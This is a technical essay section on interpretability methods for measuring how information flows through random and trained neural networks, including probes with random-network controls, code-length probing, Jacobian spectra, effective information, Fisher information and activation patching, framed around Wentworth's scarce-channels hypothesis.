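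Wentworth's argument depends on channels being scarce at the start. In this experiment, a channel for colour already existed, and training on a task that no longer required colour did not fully remove it. The networks are tiny, but the result supports his view that the starting point matters.

With photographs, the pattern depended on the training settings. Kleinman and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 to say only whether a picture's class number was odd or even. Usable information about the exact class first rose, although the task did not require it, then fell at around epoch 100 until the last layer held only what the odd-or-even answer implied. It fell only with small training batches and high learning rates. CIFAR-100, which has broader groups of related classes, showed no clear rise and fall. On that dataset, 20 epochs of early training on the exact classes improved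 final accuracy from 83.5% to 85.6%, whereas early colour training had made the checkerboard networks worse.

### How much a reader has to learn

A decoder's final performance does not measure how hard the code was to learn, and neither does mutual information with unknown weights. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) propose a way to measure this difficulty.

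They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both have a network's activations for a large set of words. Alice also has the labels, such as each word's part of speech, and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible:

1. Alice sends the labels for the first 0.1% of the data without compression, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels.
2. Both train the same decoder on the labels sent so far.
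3. Alice uses this decoder's probabilities to compress the next block, which costs −log₂ p bits for each label to which the decoder gave probability p.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with growing blocks until Bob has all the labels.

The total is called the online code length. If the activations have a simple relation to the labels, the decoder predicts well after a few blocks and the total is small. If the decoder predicts well only after seeing most of the data, the total is large even when its final accuracy is high.

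Accuracy alone can be very misleading. Voita and Titov gave every word in a vocabulary a random tag and trained decoders to predict it from word embeddings. Accuracy was 96.3% for the random tags, because the decoder could memorise the words, and 93.7% for real parts of speech. But the code was longer for the random tags, at 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real ones. Across ten decoder designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten.

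They also compared trained and random versions of ELMo, a 2018 language model whose recurrent layers pass a running state from word to word. In the random version, they kept the trained word embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. For parts of speech, first-layer accuracy was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones. The code lengths differ much more. The table gives them in kilobits for the first layer, and the last column gives the random layer's saving over the embeddings as a share of the trained layer's saving.

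| Target | Embeddings only | Random layer | Trained layer | Share of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between two words | 175 | 106 | 74 | 68% |
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 | 62% |
| Relation between two named things | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 58% |
| Type of named entity | 40 | 35 | 27 | 38% |
| Type of phrase | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 12% |
| Semantic role (such as who did what) | 381 | 365 | 212 | 9% |
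| Whether two phrases mean the same thing or person | 60 | 65 | 51 | none |

The decoder for parts of speech receives only the vector at the word itself. An embedding contains no information about the neighbouring words, so most of the information the random layer adds must have come from those words. Random layers therefore moved usable information between positions, which counts against a strict reading of the scarce channels hypothesis. However, they moved very little usable information about the last three targets.

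Trained embeddings and orthonormal replacement weights may have improved the random network's results. Orthonormal matrices preserve the lengths of vectors, so they pass signals on better than many other random matrices. The second random layer gave almost exactly the same code lengths as the first, so depth alone did not make the labels easier to decode.

The differences are also small per word. The part-of-speech data has about two million words, so the gap between 294 and 192 kilobits is roughly 0.05 bits per word. Code lengths show the gap more clearly than accuracy does because most words are easy, and any decent decoder gives nearly the same answer on them.

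### Language models with random controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns comparison with a random network into a formal test. Its title refers to a study in which a brain scanner appeared to detect social emotions in a dead fish. For decoders, which interpretability researchers call probes, the paper proposes training the same probe on 100 random versions of a network and comparing their scores with the trained network's. If none of the 100 does as well, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

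Some apparent findings failed the test. Linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random versions. *Dead Salmons* warns against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information, because much of it is present in the embeddings and survives the random layers.

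A third test used linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the random versions kept the trained embeddings. R² was about 0.45 on those embeddings and about 0.38 after the last random block, so the random blocks made the information slightly less usable but preserved most of it. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was well beyond chance.

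Probes for number tasks can also score well on untrained networks. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied a small transformer trained to find a given digit of a number in another base. Linear probes could read the intermediate results of the textbook method with an R² of up to 0.96. But many of these quantities were also substantially readable before training, so the probe results alone do not show that the network followed that method. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained probes on three kinds of number comparison in language models, and they scored 0.86 to 0.89 before the models' first training step. The probes had probably learned a value for each number from its token, which would let them score well even though the network had not compared the numbers.

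*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compared trained and untrained versions of a network that designs molecules. A linear probe predicted how drug-like a molecule was almost equally well from both, scoring 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so training had an effect that this probe couldn't detect.

Training makes a clearer difference when the answer depends on combining parts of the text. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether a linear probe can read a binding, meaning which of six values the prompt has assigned to an item. The probe's accuracy rose steadily through pretraining in Pythia models with 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and ended above chance (1 in 6). In models with 160 and 410 million parameters, it stayed flat and ended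 no better than chance.

Individual dimensions of the residual stream also become more readable with training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for small groups of dimensions that detect related tokens. The average detection score was 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in random ones, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random models' scores to similarities between the input embeddings that pass through the random weights. Geometry had a similar effect on the earlier similarity scores.

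Across these studies, random networks do best when a token's identity gives the answer away. Such a target can't tell us whether information has travelled. One way to deal with this is the conditional version that *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes, which counts only what a vector Z adds to something already known, W:

I_V(Z→Y|W) = H_V(Y|W) − H_V(Y|W,Z).

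To test the scarce channels hypothesis, Z could be GPT-2's vector at the last position, W the last token and Y the identity of a token 10, 100 or 500 positions earlier. Using random sequences of tokens would remove the ordinary regularities of text, so any usable information about Y that Z adds to W would have had to travel that far. Comparing randomly initialised and trained networks over different distances would then test Wentworth's claim fairly directly.

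*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) includes the random control in its score. It subtracts the random network's score from the trained network's score, then divides by how much full retraining on the task would improve on the random network. If the random network scores 0.5, the trained network 0.7 and a fully retrained one 0.9, the result is 0.5. The normalised score is easy to compare between tasks, but it becomes unstable when full retraining barely improves on the random network.

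### Reconstructing the input

All these probes need a particular target, but one can instead train a decoder to rebuild the whole input. Thurn, Jefferson and Erdmenger did this in *Opening the Black Box* (2024) for untrained tanh networks up to 200 layers deep, using MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

One small decoder was trained to recover the image from layer 1, another to recover layer 1 from layer 2, and so on. Chained together, the decoders could turn the activations at any depth back into an image. If the activations still contain a readable image, different inputs give different reconstructions. Otherwise, all the reconstructions look alike.

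Thurn and colleagues took 100 reconstructions, computed the standard deviation σ of each pixel's brightness across them, and averaged ½ ln(2πeσ²) over the pixels. A very negative value means the reconstructions hardly differ. In the ordered phase, the image was lost within a few layers and the average settled at around −18, which corresponds to a standard deviation of a few billionths for a typical pixel. In the chaotic phase, the image was lost more slowly, and the average reached about −13 in deep networks. Near a weight variance of 1.76, at the boundary between the phases, the average hardly changed over the full depth of the network.

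Most of the layers in the constant-width networks had 784 units, one per pixel, so these were almost exactly the networks in Jenner's counterexample. For a finite set of images, each of those layers holds all the information about its input. But when the weights were small, the decoders could no longer recover the image after a few layers, which mutual information would not have shown.

The depth at which reconstruction failed also roughly predicted the greatest depth at which the network could be trained. Finding that depth took about as long as three epochs of ordinary training. The link between the two depths supports the earlier point that successful networks tend to start from weights that pass signals on. The networks with the least usable information at the start are mostly the ones that can't be trained.

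The failure may be partly due to the decoders. Each one works from the previous decoder's output, so small errors add up and later steps can magnify them. A single decoder trained to reconstruct the image directly from layer 100 might recover more. Reconstruction also gives every pixel equal weight, including background that no task needs. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi found that the gap between random and pretrained layers varies with the network's design, which is another reason not to generalise from tanh networks to transformers.

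### Lottery tickets and channels

The exchange about lottery tickets under johnswentworth's post makes more sense in terms of usable information. MadHatter believed that a random network already contains a nearly correct model of the environment, which would make useful channels plentiful from the start. Wentworth replied that a lottery ticket is a subcircuit, not a channel. MadHatter thought this distinction must be the source of their disagreement, because a claim that useful subcircuits are scarce seemed false to him given the evidence for lottery tickets.

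The hypothesis as first published is weaker than MadHatter's version. It holds that a random network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from its starting weights. That subnetwork is a good starting point for training, but it doesn't yet contain a correct model.

The random exclusive-or layer shows how a subcircuit can exist without a channel. Suppose the next unit adds up all 768 activations. Their average is about 0.56 whether a and b agree or differ, so the unit receives almost no usable signal about Y. If we delete every unit whose two weights have the same sign, the remaining activations average 0.33 when a and b agree and 0.80 when they differ, so the same next unit can easily read Y. The remaining units were already a useful subcircuit before the deletion, but their signal didn't reach the next unit until we removed the others.

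A subcircuit is a set of parts that would compute something useful if the other parts were removed. A channel is a relation between two places in the running network that lets a reader at one learn about the other. Under these definitions, both men could be right about the same random network. Wentworth never gave this definition of a channel in the thread, but it fits his picture of parts along a path that each have to pass on the right signal.

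Deleting the right units is also a form of optimisation. In the example, it takes one yes-or-no decision for each of 768 units, and those decisions require knowing what Y is. A training method that only removed weights would still have to find the right ones to remove. The existence of tickets therefore doesn't show that channels arise without optimisation, although it may mean that training has less to do than if it had to build every part from scratch.

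In this example, the amount of usable information depends as much on the next unit as on the layer. With fixed, equal weights, the unit got almost no information, while a linear decoder that could choose its weights got about 1 bit. Training can also find such weights, which is easy for the exclusive-or but not for the parity of 20 bits.

### Choosing the decoder and the target

Measuring usable information requires choosing a decoder family instead of a bin width or noise level. This choice is easier to justify but can change the result just as much. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested whether a probe could predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, while the model was still working on multiple-choice questions. A linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, and a probe with its own attention mechanism was right 87.98% of the time. An attention probe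 trained on random labels reached 28.24%. Using only the linear probe would have led to the conclusion that the answer was barely present.

A decoder can also be too powerful. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites earlier work on probing for the point that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input. Such a probe would score equally well on random and trained layers, so its score would distinguish them no better than mutual information does. A failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at that point in the network.

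The best decoder for Wentworth's question probably resembles the part of the network that has to use the signal. A single linear map followed by ReLU is a reasonable model of what the next layer can do. Online code lengths with such a decoder would also show how many examples are needed to decode the signal, which is closer to the optimisation he had in mind than a final score. The random and trained networks should be tested with the same decoder, number of examples and targets, and the result is more convincing if it holds for several decoder families.

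The choice of target is harder to settle. In Voita and Titov's table, random layers provide between 0% and 68% of the saving depending on the target, with the same network and decoder. A researcher could therefore defend or reject the claim that random networks discard information by choosing which target to report.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that needs no target. Epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, is the amount of structure that a reader with limited computing time can extract from some data. Suppose we have to describe the data X with a model P, which must run within a fixed time. The full description consists of the model, whose length is |P| bits, and then the data as compressed with the model's probabilities. We choose the P that minimises

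|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E is the average over the data. The epiplexity is the first term, the size of the best model. The second term, which Finzi and colleagues call time-bounded entropy, is what remains unpredictable to this reader.

A file that repeats one character has little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy. The output of a good random number generator has almost no epiplexity but a lot of time-bounded entropy, because no fast algorithm can find a pattern in it, even though a short program produced it. Computer code and photographs of animals have more epiplexity, since a model can learn a lot of structure that helps to predict them. Like usable information, epiplexity depends on the reader, and computation can increase it.

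Finding the shortest possible model is impractical, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from how a neural network learns. Their simpler estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. For example, if a network's loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits to 1 bit per example over the first 1,000 examples, then stays at 1 bit for another 9,000, the area is 1,500 bits. This estimates how much the network had to learn, and the remaining 10,000 bits are what it could not predict. Voita and Titov use the same subtraction to split the length of their online code into bits for the decoder and bits for the labels. Finzi and colleagues also give a more rigorous estimate that compares a teacher model with a student.

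They designed epiplexity for choosing training data. They report that it tracks how well models transfer to new tasks, and use it to explain why training on text transfers more broadly than training on images. Epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to a particular task, and they say explicitly that a high value guarantees nothing about such a task.

Applying epiplexity to the activations of a random network would be a new use, and the result could be misleading. For example, the token embeddings of an untrained GPT-2 are 50,257 vectors of 768 random numbers. A model of these activations could lower its loss by memorising the vectors for tokens that recur often, up to about 39 million numbers. Epiplexity would count these numbers as structure, although they describe the network's random weights and add nothing to the information in the list of tokens. A random network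 could then score higher than a trained one whose vectors follow a simpler pattern. Measuring the same area under the loss curve for a decoder that predicts a property of the input would avoid most of this problem, but researchers would again have to choose the property.

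## Measuring flow by perturbing the network

A decoder's success shows that information can be recovered from a layer, but not that later layers use it. Correlations between units don't show this either. Suppose an early unit and a late unit both become active whenever a prompt is in French. The early unit may feed the late one, or both may detect the language from the first word through separate routes. To find out, we can switch off the early unit and see whether the late one changes.

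### The Jacobian

The simplest version of this test uses very small changes. Let s be a list of earlier activations and t a list of later ones. The Jacobian J is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂tᵢ/∂sⱼ, the rate at which tᵢ changes with sⱼ when the other entries of s stay fixed. If we add a small vector δ to s, t changes by approximately Jδ.

Suppose a Jacobian has rows (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1). If we raise both earlier activations by 0.01, both later ones rise by 0.02. If we raise the first by 0.01 and lower the second by 0.01, the later ones change by 0.002 and −0.002. The matrix therefore multiplies small changes by 2 in one direction and by 0.2 in the perpendicular direction. These factors are its singular values. The matrix has one strong channel and one weak one, although all four of its entries are close to 1.

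In larger matrices we can count the strong directions with the participation ratio, (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴, where the σᵢ are the singular values. It equals the number of directions when all the singular values are the same, and 1 when only one is nonzero. Here it is 1.02.

### Do many nudges have the same effect?

In a comment on johnswentworth's post, MadHatter argued that offsetting any vector in a random transformer would cause a "small but full-rank update" at every point downstream. Wentworth replied that a single nudge produces a vector, which has no rank in this sense. Rank applies instead to the matrix of derivatives, which has only a few large singular values if small changes at many upstream places all cause nearly the same change downstream, or changes that lie within a few dimensions.

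Wentworth expected this test to agree with the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which he and MadHatter had already discussed. His reason was that networks are smooth in practice, because otherwise their gradients would explode.

The two tests can disagree even for a linear network, which is as smooth as possible. Suppose t = Js, with the matrix above. If the earlier activations vary equally in every direction, the covariance of t has eigenvalues in the ratio 100 to 1, the squares of the singular values. But if real inputs have ten times the standard deviation along the weak direction as along the strong one, the two eigenvalues are equal. The tests can disagree because the covariance depends on which signals the data contain, while the Jacobian describes how the network would respond to any small signal.

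MadHatter then computed the Jacobian of the last residual stream with respect to the first, for one token near the end of a 1,024-token context window and for a pair of tokens two positions apart. Many singular values were close to zero, but many others were not far below the largest. He conceded that the Jacobian was not full rank, though it had far more than a handful of strong directions. He didn't say whether the network's weights were random or trained, so the result doesn't support either side. He also noted that a proper answer would need Jacobians over many tokens, which would take a while to compute.

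The shape of the spectrum also doesn't show how large the singular values are overall. With the near-uniform attention that MadHatter described, the Jacobian between two positions late in a long context could have hundreds of similar, tiny singular values. There would then be many weak channels between the positions. Whether that counts as scarcity depends on whether Wentworth's argument requires few channels or weak ones.

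### Singular values at initialisation

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the full distribution of singular values for wide random networks without skip connections. The average squared singular value from input to output is χᴸ, where L is the number of layers and χ is the quantity that separates the ordered phase from the chaotic one. With χ = 0.9 and 50 layers, a typical nudge to the input shrinks to about 7% of its size. At the boundary between the phases, where χ = 1, the average stays at 1 at any depth.

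But the values spread out around that average. In a linear network with Gaussian weights, the variance of the squared singular values after L layers equals L. Most end up near zero, while the largest grows to roughly 2.7 times L. With N units per layer, the participation ratio is therefore N/(L + 1). For 768 units, that is 384 after one layer and 59 after twelve. For ReLU the formula becomes N/(2L + 1), which gives 31 after twelve layers.

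This gives Wentworth's hypothesis some support that mutual information could not provide. The linear network is reversible, like Jenner's, yet most small signals become faint compared with a few dozen strong ones. However, the strong directions arise by chance from the random weights and are unrelated to the environment.

This spreading can be avoided with orthogonal weights and an activation function such as tanh. All the singular values can then stay close to 1 even in a deep network, so small signals pass through about equally in every direction. This property is called dynamical isometry, and ReLU networks can't achieve it. Pennington and colleagues trained networks of 200 layers on CIFAR-10 and found that the most isometric ones learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU ones, although every network started at χ = 1. Isometry also persisted for some time into training.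 *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (2018) extends the theory to networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output as a transformer does, and finds that isometry is then possible with any activation function.

### Random and trained transformers

Two studies from 2026 compare Jacobians in transformers before and after training. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) measures how unequal the Jacobian's singular values are in individual blocks of GPT-2, each made up of one layer's attention and MLP. Its score d is 0 when all the singular values are equal. For a block of width N, the participation ratio is 1/(d² + 1/N), which gives the last two columns below. This conversion is rough if the published scores are averages over blocks.

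| Model | Width | Score, random | Score, trained | Directions, random | Directions, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 0.025 | 0.297 | 520 | 11 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 0.026 | 0.242 | 610 | 17 |
| GPT-2 large | 1,280 | 0.025 | 0.155 | 710 | 40 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 0.024 | 0.122 | 830 | 64 |

Thakur and Khoury tested whether training pushes blocks towards isometry and found that it pushes them away. Random blocks pass on small changes fairly evenly in hundreds of directions, while trained blocks strongly favour a few.

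Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers of OLMo 3 7B, whose residual stream has 4,096 entries. They used 1,000 text samples and three versions of the model, including the untrained one. They counted directions by effective rank, exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is each squared singular value's share of the total. The effective rank was about 326 before training and about 42 at the end of pretraining. In trained Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 7.

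They describe the fall in OLMo as two orders of magnitude, but the score fell from 326 to 42, a factor of about 8. The true factor may be larger. They kept only 512 singular values while multiplying the matrices, so no product could score above 512. A single layer of the untrained model, measured without this limit, scored about 4,006.

The paper's claim that only about seven input directions "survive end-to-end" in Llama is too strong. Suppose one singular value is 100 and the other 4,095 are all 1. The effective rank is about 20, even though those 4,095 directions pass through with their size unchanged. Effective rank shows that trained models amplify a few directions far more than the rest, but not that they erase the rest. The injectivity theorem suggests that the other directions aren't erased.

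Fernando and Guitchounts compared the directions that one layer writes to most strongly with those that the next layer reads most strongly, and found a match at or near chance in every model, trained or not. Wentworth's expectation that training would tune each part along a route to pass on the right signal might suggest a closer match. The skip connection may explain the result, since a signal can stay in the residual stream for many layers without the next layer having to relay it.

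Within one position, the untrained transformer already lets small changes through in hundreds of directions, and training concentrates its sensitivity on far fewer. These results count against the simple idea that training opens closed channels. They don't cover signals between positions, because Fernando and Guitchounts gave each block a context of one token, so attention had no other positions to read from. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the Jacobian between positions can be measured. It computed this Jacobian exactly from the middle block to the last block, one token ahead, on 96 prompts in four trained models. Repeating the calculation on untrained copies, at longer distances, would give direct evidence about the hypothesis.

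Jacobians can also distinguish trained transformers from random ones, which Heap and colleagues' scores for single latents often could not do. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined how earlier latents affect later ones and found the Jacobian substantially sparser in trained models than in re-initialised ones, so each later latent depends on fewer earlier ones. This is closer to the separate channels Wentworth had in mind, though the result depends on how the autoencoders divide up the activations.

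### Effective information

Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, combined perturbation with mutual information. Instead of nudging a layer, they replace all of its activations with random noise:

1. Give each unit in the layer an independent random value, drawn uniformly from the range that its activation function can produce.
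2. Compute the next layer's activations from these values.
3. Repeat many times, sorting the activations of both layers into bins.
4. Compute the mutual information between the two layers' binned states.

The result is the effective information from one layer to the next. Because the experimenter created the noise, any information about it in the next layer must have come through the weights. The method uses no dataset, which Mattsson and colleagues regard as an advantage because they want to explain how networks behave on unseen inputs.

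Effective information equals sensitivity minus degeneracy. Sensitivity is the mutual information between each earlier unit and each later unit when only that earlier unit is perturbed, summed over all pairs. Degeneracy is the part of the sensitivity that is lost when all the earlier units vary at once. For example, let two units each output 0 or 1 at random, and let a third unit add them up. If one input stays at 0, the sum equals the other input, so each input contributes 1 bit and the sensitivity is 2 bits. When both vary, the sum is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the effective information is 1.5 bits. The degeneracy is 0.5 bits, because a sum of 1 doesn't show which input was on.

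Mattsson and colleagues tracked both parts of effective information, sensitivity and degeneracy, from random initialisation through training in very small sigmoid networks. One network classified iris flowers from four measurements, and the other classified the digits 0 to 4 from images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels. Effective information changed most while the loss was falling fastest, and was generally flat once the networks were overfitting. In many hidden and output layers, sensitivity rose first, which raised effective information, and degeneracy rose later, which lowered it. The way these two quantities changed during training differed more between layers in the digit network than in the iris network. When the researchers added redundant layers, both quantities hardly changed in those layers.

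The early rise may be due more to the size of the weights than to what the network learned. For a single sigmoid connection, effective information peaks at a weight of about 2.7, then falls as the unit saturates. The starting weights in a layer with six inputs were at most 0.41, so almost any growth would have increased sensitivity. A random network with larger weights would be a useful control, as it was for the other binned scores.

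The number of bins also affects the result. Mattsson and colleagues found that changing it alters the height of the curve for a single connection but not its general shape. A simplified version of the measure, which sums over pairs of units while all the inputs vary, settled at about the same value once there were enough bins. The full measure can't do this for a typical layer because its exact value is infinite. It also needed about 10 million samples for layers of only six units, which makes it infeasible for a layer of 768 units.

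Noise can send information through connections that carry none on real data. Suppose two earlier units always have equal activations on real inputs, and a later unit computes their difference. The later unit's output is then constant and carries no information, but under independent noise it varies widely, which gives the unit a high effective information score. Training adjusts weights only for the activations that occur in training, so a change in effective information may reflect behaviour that never occurs when the network is used.

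### Units that relay information

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, kept the real data and used perturbation as a check. They asked which hidden units carry the information linking the true digit in an MNIST image to the digit the network predicts. Their measure, relay information, is the information shared by the true digit, the prediction and a chosen set of hidden units, given the states of all the other hidden units. They rounded each hidden unit's state to one of two values.

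The network had 20 hidden units, which can form over a million sets. A faster search starts with all 20 and repeatedly drops the unit whose removal loses the least information, which takes 210 evaluations. Fewer than 0.9% of all sets carried more information than the one this search found.

To check the method, Hintze and Adami built a second network from ten smaller ones, each with two hidden units and trained to recognise one digit. The search correctly identified the pair responsible for each digit. They also knocked out units by setting their activations to zero. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in the damage this caused in the composite network, and at least 45% in an ordinary network trained on all ten digits. In the ordinary network, each digit's information was spread across many units, many of which were redundant.

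The check is useful because a unit can carry information that the network ignores or that is also available elsewhere. Hintze and Adami chose zero as the nearest equivalent to removing the unit, but zero isn't a neutral value for every unit. They point out that if a unit always outputs 1, forcing it to 1 would make it look useless, while forcing it to −1 might do a lot of damage.

They note that the randomly initialised network classifies images more or less at random, so the mutual information between the true and predicted digits is low. As with the untrained classifier discussed earlier, this describes only the final decision, not the information in the hidden layer.

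### Fisher information

In *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks*, Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues (2025) perturb a quantity in the world, such as an object's position, and ask how precisely each layer's activations reveal the change. Fisher information about a quantity θ is

I(θ) = E[(∂ log p(x;θ)/∂θ)²],

where p(x;θ) is the probability density of the noisy data x. No unbiased estimate of θ can have a variance below 1/I(θ). (Achille and colleagues used Fisher information about a network's weights, which is a different quantity.)

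For a single activation with Gaussian noise of fixed size, the Fisher information is the squared change in the mean per unit of θ, divided by the noise variance. If moving an object by 1 millimetre shifts the mean by 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the Fisher information is 4/0.25 = 16, and the smallest possible error is 0.25 millimetres. Multiplying the activation by 5 scales the shift and the noise equally, so the Fisher information doesn't change. It is finite without added noise because the data is already noisy. In a network without skip connections, it can't rise from one layer to the next.

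Weimar and colleagues estimated information flow in networks that located a shape on a slide from very noisy camera images, and in others trained on artificial Gaussian data. With random weights, each irreversible step lost a significant portion of the information. After training, almost all of the information reached the output for the Gaussian data, and about 80% did for the camera images. The 20% loss seems to come from the range of positions the network had to cover, since it disappeared when they trained the network on only the three central positions.

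Of the measurements in this section, this one comes closest to what Wentworth described, in which a network loses information at initialisation and training prevents the loss. However, much of the effect comes from the network's shape, which narrowed to 50 units and then to a single output. If the noise is equal in all directions, one linear unit with random weights keeps on average 1/50 of the Fisher information in a layer of 50, while a unit with the right weights can keep all of it. A random linear layer that stays 50 units wide almost surely loses none. The result therefore applies to networks that reduce their input to a few numbers. Weimar and colleagues leave skip connections, which transformers rely on, to future work.

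### Activation patching

In language models, the usual perturbation is activation patching. Researchers run the model on one prompt and save its activations, then run it on a second prompt that calls for a different answer. During the second run, they overwrite one activation with the saved one and let the model compute everything downstream. If the answer changes to the first prompt's answer, the patched activation carried information that the model uses.

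For example, *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) studied models that learn copying rules from examples in the prompt. In the corrupted prompts, the labels followed a different rule. The experimenters then restored only the clean inputs that determine where second-layer attention looks and what it copies. This was enough to recover full accuracy on one copying task.

A patch can succeed for uninteresting reasons, so it needs a baseline. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used two baselines. The first patched in saved activations from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, to test whether the effect depended on particular words. The second patched the same number of randomly chosen attention heads outside the supposed circuit.

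Random networks are another necessary baseline, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* shows for a more elaborate form of patching. Researchers first learn a map from the activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. They then swap one variable's value between two inputs and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. With flexible nonlinear maps, the prediction was right over 80% of the time in randomly initialised models. In randomly initialised Pythia models, it was nearly always right on a task about which person in a sentence receives something. Experimenters might have credited the network with accuracy that came from the learned map, just as they might with an overly powerful decoder. The paper notes that requiring a linear map avoids this problem, but then the test misses any variable that the network encodes nonlinearly.

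Patching is also harder to apply to Wentworth's question because an untrained model gives no meaningful answer for the patch to restore. Researchers would instead have to measure how far the patch moves a later activation vector, compared with how much that vector normally differs between prompts.

### Small nudges and large ones

A Jacobian describes how a network responds only to small changes around the activations where it is computed. If the weighted sum entering a ReLU unit is −0.01, the derivative is zero and the unit appears to pass on no information, although raising the sum by 0.02 would switch it on. A tanh unit whose weighted sum is always near 5 or −5 has a derivative of about 0.0002 at both points, but it can still pass on a yes-or-no signal perfectly because its output is almost exactly 1 or −1. Training often produces units like this in tanh networks, so a Jacobian can underestimate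 how much information a trained network passes on. Averaging Jacobians over many inputs doesn't fix this, because the derivative of such a unit is tiny for every input.

Larger perturbations detect such switches but can push the network into states that it never reaches on real inputs. Uniform noise does this most severely, and setting a unit to zero can do it too. Patching does it less because each patched activation comes from a real prompt, but that activation may never occur together with the network's other activations on a real input. All three methods can also miss a signal that matters if they change one unit at a time, because when two units carry the same signal, removing either one may have no effect.

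Changing the input avoids the unnatural states. We could replace one token 500 positions back with another that fits the text, then measure how far the last token's vector moves in both the random and the trained network. The change would be of a size that occurs in real text, and it could affect the last position only if the network carried the signal there. The test doesn't show which route the signal took, and if the vector moved only a little in the random network, we still wouldn't know how easily training could amplify that movement.
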